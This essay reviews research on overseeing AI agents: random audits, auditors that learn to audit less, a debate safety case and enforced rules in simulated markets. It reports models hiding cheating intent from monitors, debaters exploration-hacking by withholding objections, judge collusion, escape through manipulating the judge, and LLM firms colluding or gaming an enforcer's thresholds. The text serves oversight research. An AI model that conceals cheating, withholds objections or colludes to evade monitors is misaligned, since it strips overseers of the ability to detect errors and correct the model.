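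Hochberg considers two alternatives. Developers can ensure that cheating earns nothing even when it goes unnoticed, for example by closing the loophole it relies on. Concealment then only lowers an agent's payoff, but developers can close only the loopholes they know about. They can also reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, this reward would have to exceed 0.60, and developers would have to check some reports so that agents did not give up on difficult but solvable tasks.

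Some experimental evidence supports the concern. In one study that Hochberg cites, researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. OpenAI leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, and gives the same risk as its reason.

### Auditors that stop auditing

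The calculations above assume that the developer sets the audit rate. In recursive oversight, the auditor may be another trained model whose own rewards determine how often it audits. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that stronger sanctions can reduce auditing in that case.

Suppose an auditor gains 10 points for catching a bad answer, loses 2 for auditing a good one, and loses another 1 for every audit. Auditing breaks even when 25% of answers are bad. The solver gains 2 points from giving a bad answer and loses 20 if an audit exposes it, so giving bad answers breaks even when the auditor checks 10% of answers. In the only equilibrium, 25% of answers are bad and the auditor checks 10% of all answers.

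Doubling the sanction to 40 lowers the audit rate to 5%, but 25% of answers are still bad. The auditor checks less often because auditing would become unprofitable if the answers improved any further. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 to 100 reduces the share of bad answers to about 3%. But this reward far exceeds the solver's loss, so a cooperating solver and auditor could profit from staging violations for the auditor to catch, as in the earlier model of repeated reviews.

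Agarwal and colleagues instead use a program that adjusts both agents' rewards as they learn. In tests on programming problems with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best baselines. A simpler safeguard would be to let software outside the auditor's control choose which answers the auditor must check. This would restore the fixed audit rate that Becker's calculation assumes, but the developer would still have to ensure that the auditor checks carefully.

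### Debaters that leave reward unclaimed

Auditors look for traces of what an agent did, but a debater that notices a flaw and keeps quiet may leave none. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI propose using a different kind of evidence, namely whether the debater could have received more reward by pointing the flaw out.

The proposal is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its hypothetical scenario, an AI company uses a model for research that would take a person one or two weeks. One copy of the model advises the developers but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre, which the developers reset after each run of about 12 hours. The company trains the system through debate and keeps training it during use.

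The argument has four main steps. First, training must bring the debaters close to an equilibrium. Second, the debaters must answer nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. Third, continued training must keep the error rate low. Fourth, the few remaining errors must not be enough to cause serious harm. The team had prover-estimator debate in mind for the second step.

Two debaters that both stay silent about flaws would undermine the first step. Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of winning if he stays silent and a 90% chance if he points out a flaw. In a constant-sum debate, staying silent lowers his chance of winning by 40 percentage points, whatever Alice does in return. But if he is exploration hacking, he never tries the objection, so training cannot reinforce it.

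An exploration guarantee would be evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward than the current one. If developers could show that switching strategies would raise Bob's average reward by at most 0.02, he could be withholding an objection that would add 0.4 to his reward in at most 5% of debates. This limit would apply regardless of why he was silent. But the guarantee would do little to limit how often he withholds objections that the judge can barely follow. If such an objection would add only 0.01 to his reward, he could withhold it every time.

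Nobody knows how to obtain a robust guarantee of this kind. The team suggests several approaches:

- Train a separate model to predict how much a debater would gain from further exploration.
- Draw many answers from a trusted model and estimate from the best of them how much improvement is possible.
- Freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was already playing well.
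- Examine the model's internal structure for signs that additional training data would have an unusually large effect.

The third test works only if Bob is trying to win, because Alice's reward will also stay high if he is still withholding his best objections. A trusted model, by contrast, may be honest but too weak to find the objections that a stronger debater is hiding, so its best answer sets only a lower limit on what the debater could have earned.

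### Doubts about the debate safety case

One commenter on the safety case argued that fully solving exploration hacking would be nearly as hard as alignment. For example, a model might know a password that the judge could check instantly but that random exploration would never produce. To rule out every such secret, developers would have to ensure that the model revealed everything it knew that they could verify. The commenter also doubted that developers could tell when even a well-intentioned debater had explored enough, because more training would probably always bring some improvement.

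The team had argued that looking for forgone reward is easier to define than looking for scheming. That seems right, but a well-defined problem can still be extremely hard. The safety case tolerates a small share of errors, so debaters don't have to reveal every secret. The password example is most serious when one withheld fact would change the answers to many questions.

Another commenter expected the debaters, the simulated human judge, or all three together to persuade people to release them from the data centre, and thought two superhuman debaters would be more likely to compete at manipulating the judge than to explain difficult truths. An author agreed that the low-stakes assumption was the weakest part of the argument and that the deployment rules might not hold. The author was also unsure whether debaters would become honest, but hoped recursive debate would help because a debater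 can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative move.

Kenton and colleagues found that their critic reduced judge hacking, but only under a word limit, which gives both sides some support. Their debaters were far from superhuman.

Collusion that includes the judge is harder to detect. In the safety case, a model simulates the human judge during training. If this model sided with Alice whenever Bob raised a certain objection, Bob would gain no reward by raising it, so even a perfect exploration test would not detect that he was withholding it. An author acknowledged that the safety case barely addresses this problem, but suggested that the same methods might apply to the judge, and that the judge may be incapable of exploration hacking because it needs only human-level ability in a narrow domain.

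A weaker judge may be less able to scheme, but the experiments with weak judges show that it is also easier to exploit. Developers could reduce the risk from a scheming judge by having people judge a random sample of debates, without telling the judge model which ones. If the model misrepresented human judgement in 2% of debates, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. These audits would not reveal errors that people share with the model.

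Human judges may also face questions unlike any they have considered before. In the discussion, the team said it was looking for protocols that report uncertainty in such cases. It accepted that developers might stop using debate if too many important questions were like this.

### Written rules and enforced rules

The review game already gives agents a written rule, and most of them learn to break it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a simulated market to test whether enforcement makes a difference. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as its total output rose. Firms can collude in such a market without communicating if each takes over one product and leaves the other to its rival.

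The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using three models and the three possible pairs of different models. The first condition had no rule. In the second, the firms' prompts prohibited collusion. In the third, a program monitored the public market data for signs of collusion and responded with warnings, fines and suspensions. Fines rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and firms could regain good standing by competing again.

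| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference, and with GPT-5 Mini the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the score for all six combinations of models through frequent sanctions. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. In Becker's case, by contrast, audits are rare and offenders seldom face them.

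The experiment does not isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under the enforced rule also received a notice each round about their status and how to recover from a penalty. In Cahyono's experiment, a message that named the violation changed GPT-6-Luna's behaviour much more than an unexplained penalty did, so the notices may have contributed to the rule's effect.

The enforcer also monitored market concentration and specialisation, the same features the researchers used to score collusion. Firms could have lowered their scores by staying below the enforcer's thresholds while colluding in another way. Total profits fell by 16% compared with the market without a rule, but the fines contributed to the fall, so it is not clear evidence of less collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed thresholds may be subject to Goodhart's law.

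Other experiments suggest that the response to oversight depends on the agent. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez studied three models that set prices in competing pairs. Vetoing suspicious prices brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, whereas asking the model to revise them worked better for DeepSeek-Chat V3. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above that level under both measures and when the overseer only logged its decisions.

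*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The agent's profile instructed it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. Sanctions had little effect on this agent because it did not see them as a penalty.

The finding that a written prohibition failed seems more likely to apply to overseers than the finding that enforcement succeeded. The review game supports the same conclusion, although Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. Enforcement in the market was easier because the firms' output was public and the researchers could calculate what competition would look like. Oversight often lacks these advantages. A program can check whether a reviewer received a complete log, as in PROVE, but not whether the reviewer thought carefully about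 it.

### What each remedy has to assume

| Remedy | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Random audits | Agents cannot erase the evidence or predict the audits, and they respond to the sanctions |
| Exploration guarantees | The search covers strategies that agents may be hiding, and the judge rewards sound criticism |
| Enforced rules | Violations show up in reliable data, and the enforcer has no stake in overlooking them |

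Unpredictable audits are probably the easiest of these to arrange. Developers can select cases after the agents finish, using random numbers that the agents cannot access. Protecting the evidence is harder but still a fairly ordinary security problem, since developers can store logs where the agents have no permission to change them. Neither measure helps when the violation is a poor judgement that looks careful.

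Giving an enforcer a separate name or prompt is not enough to place it outside the game. In Baltaji and Varshney's experiment, the leader shared in the group's earnings and punished players less when they paid it. A program with fixed rules cannot take payments, but agents can learn to satisfy its measurements without changing the behaviour it is meant to measure. A model acting as the enforcer can consider more evidence, but its developers then have to decide who audits it.

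Thorough exploration is the assumption furthest from being met. It is also the only one that addresses criticism a debater never voices, because neither a secure log nor a fixed rule can identify an objection missing from the record. Developers can test for withheld criticism in a limited way by planting flaws they know a debater can recognise. A debater that doesn't report them has either failed to look or kept quiet, but one that does may have done so only because it recognised the test.
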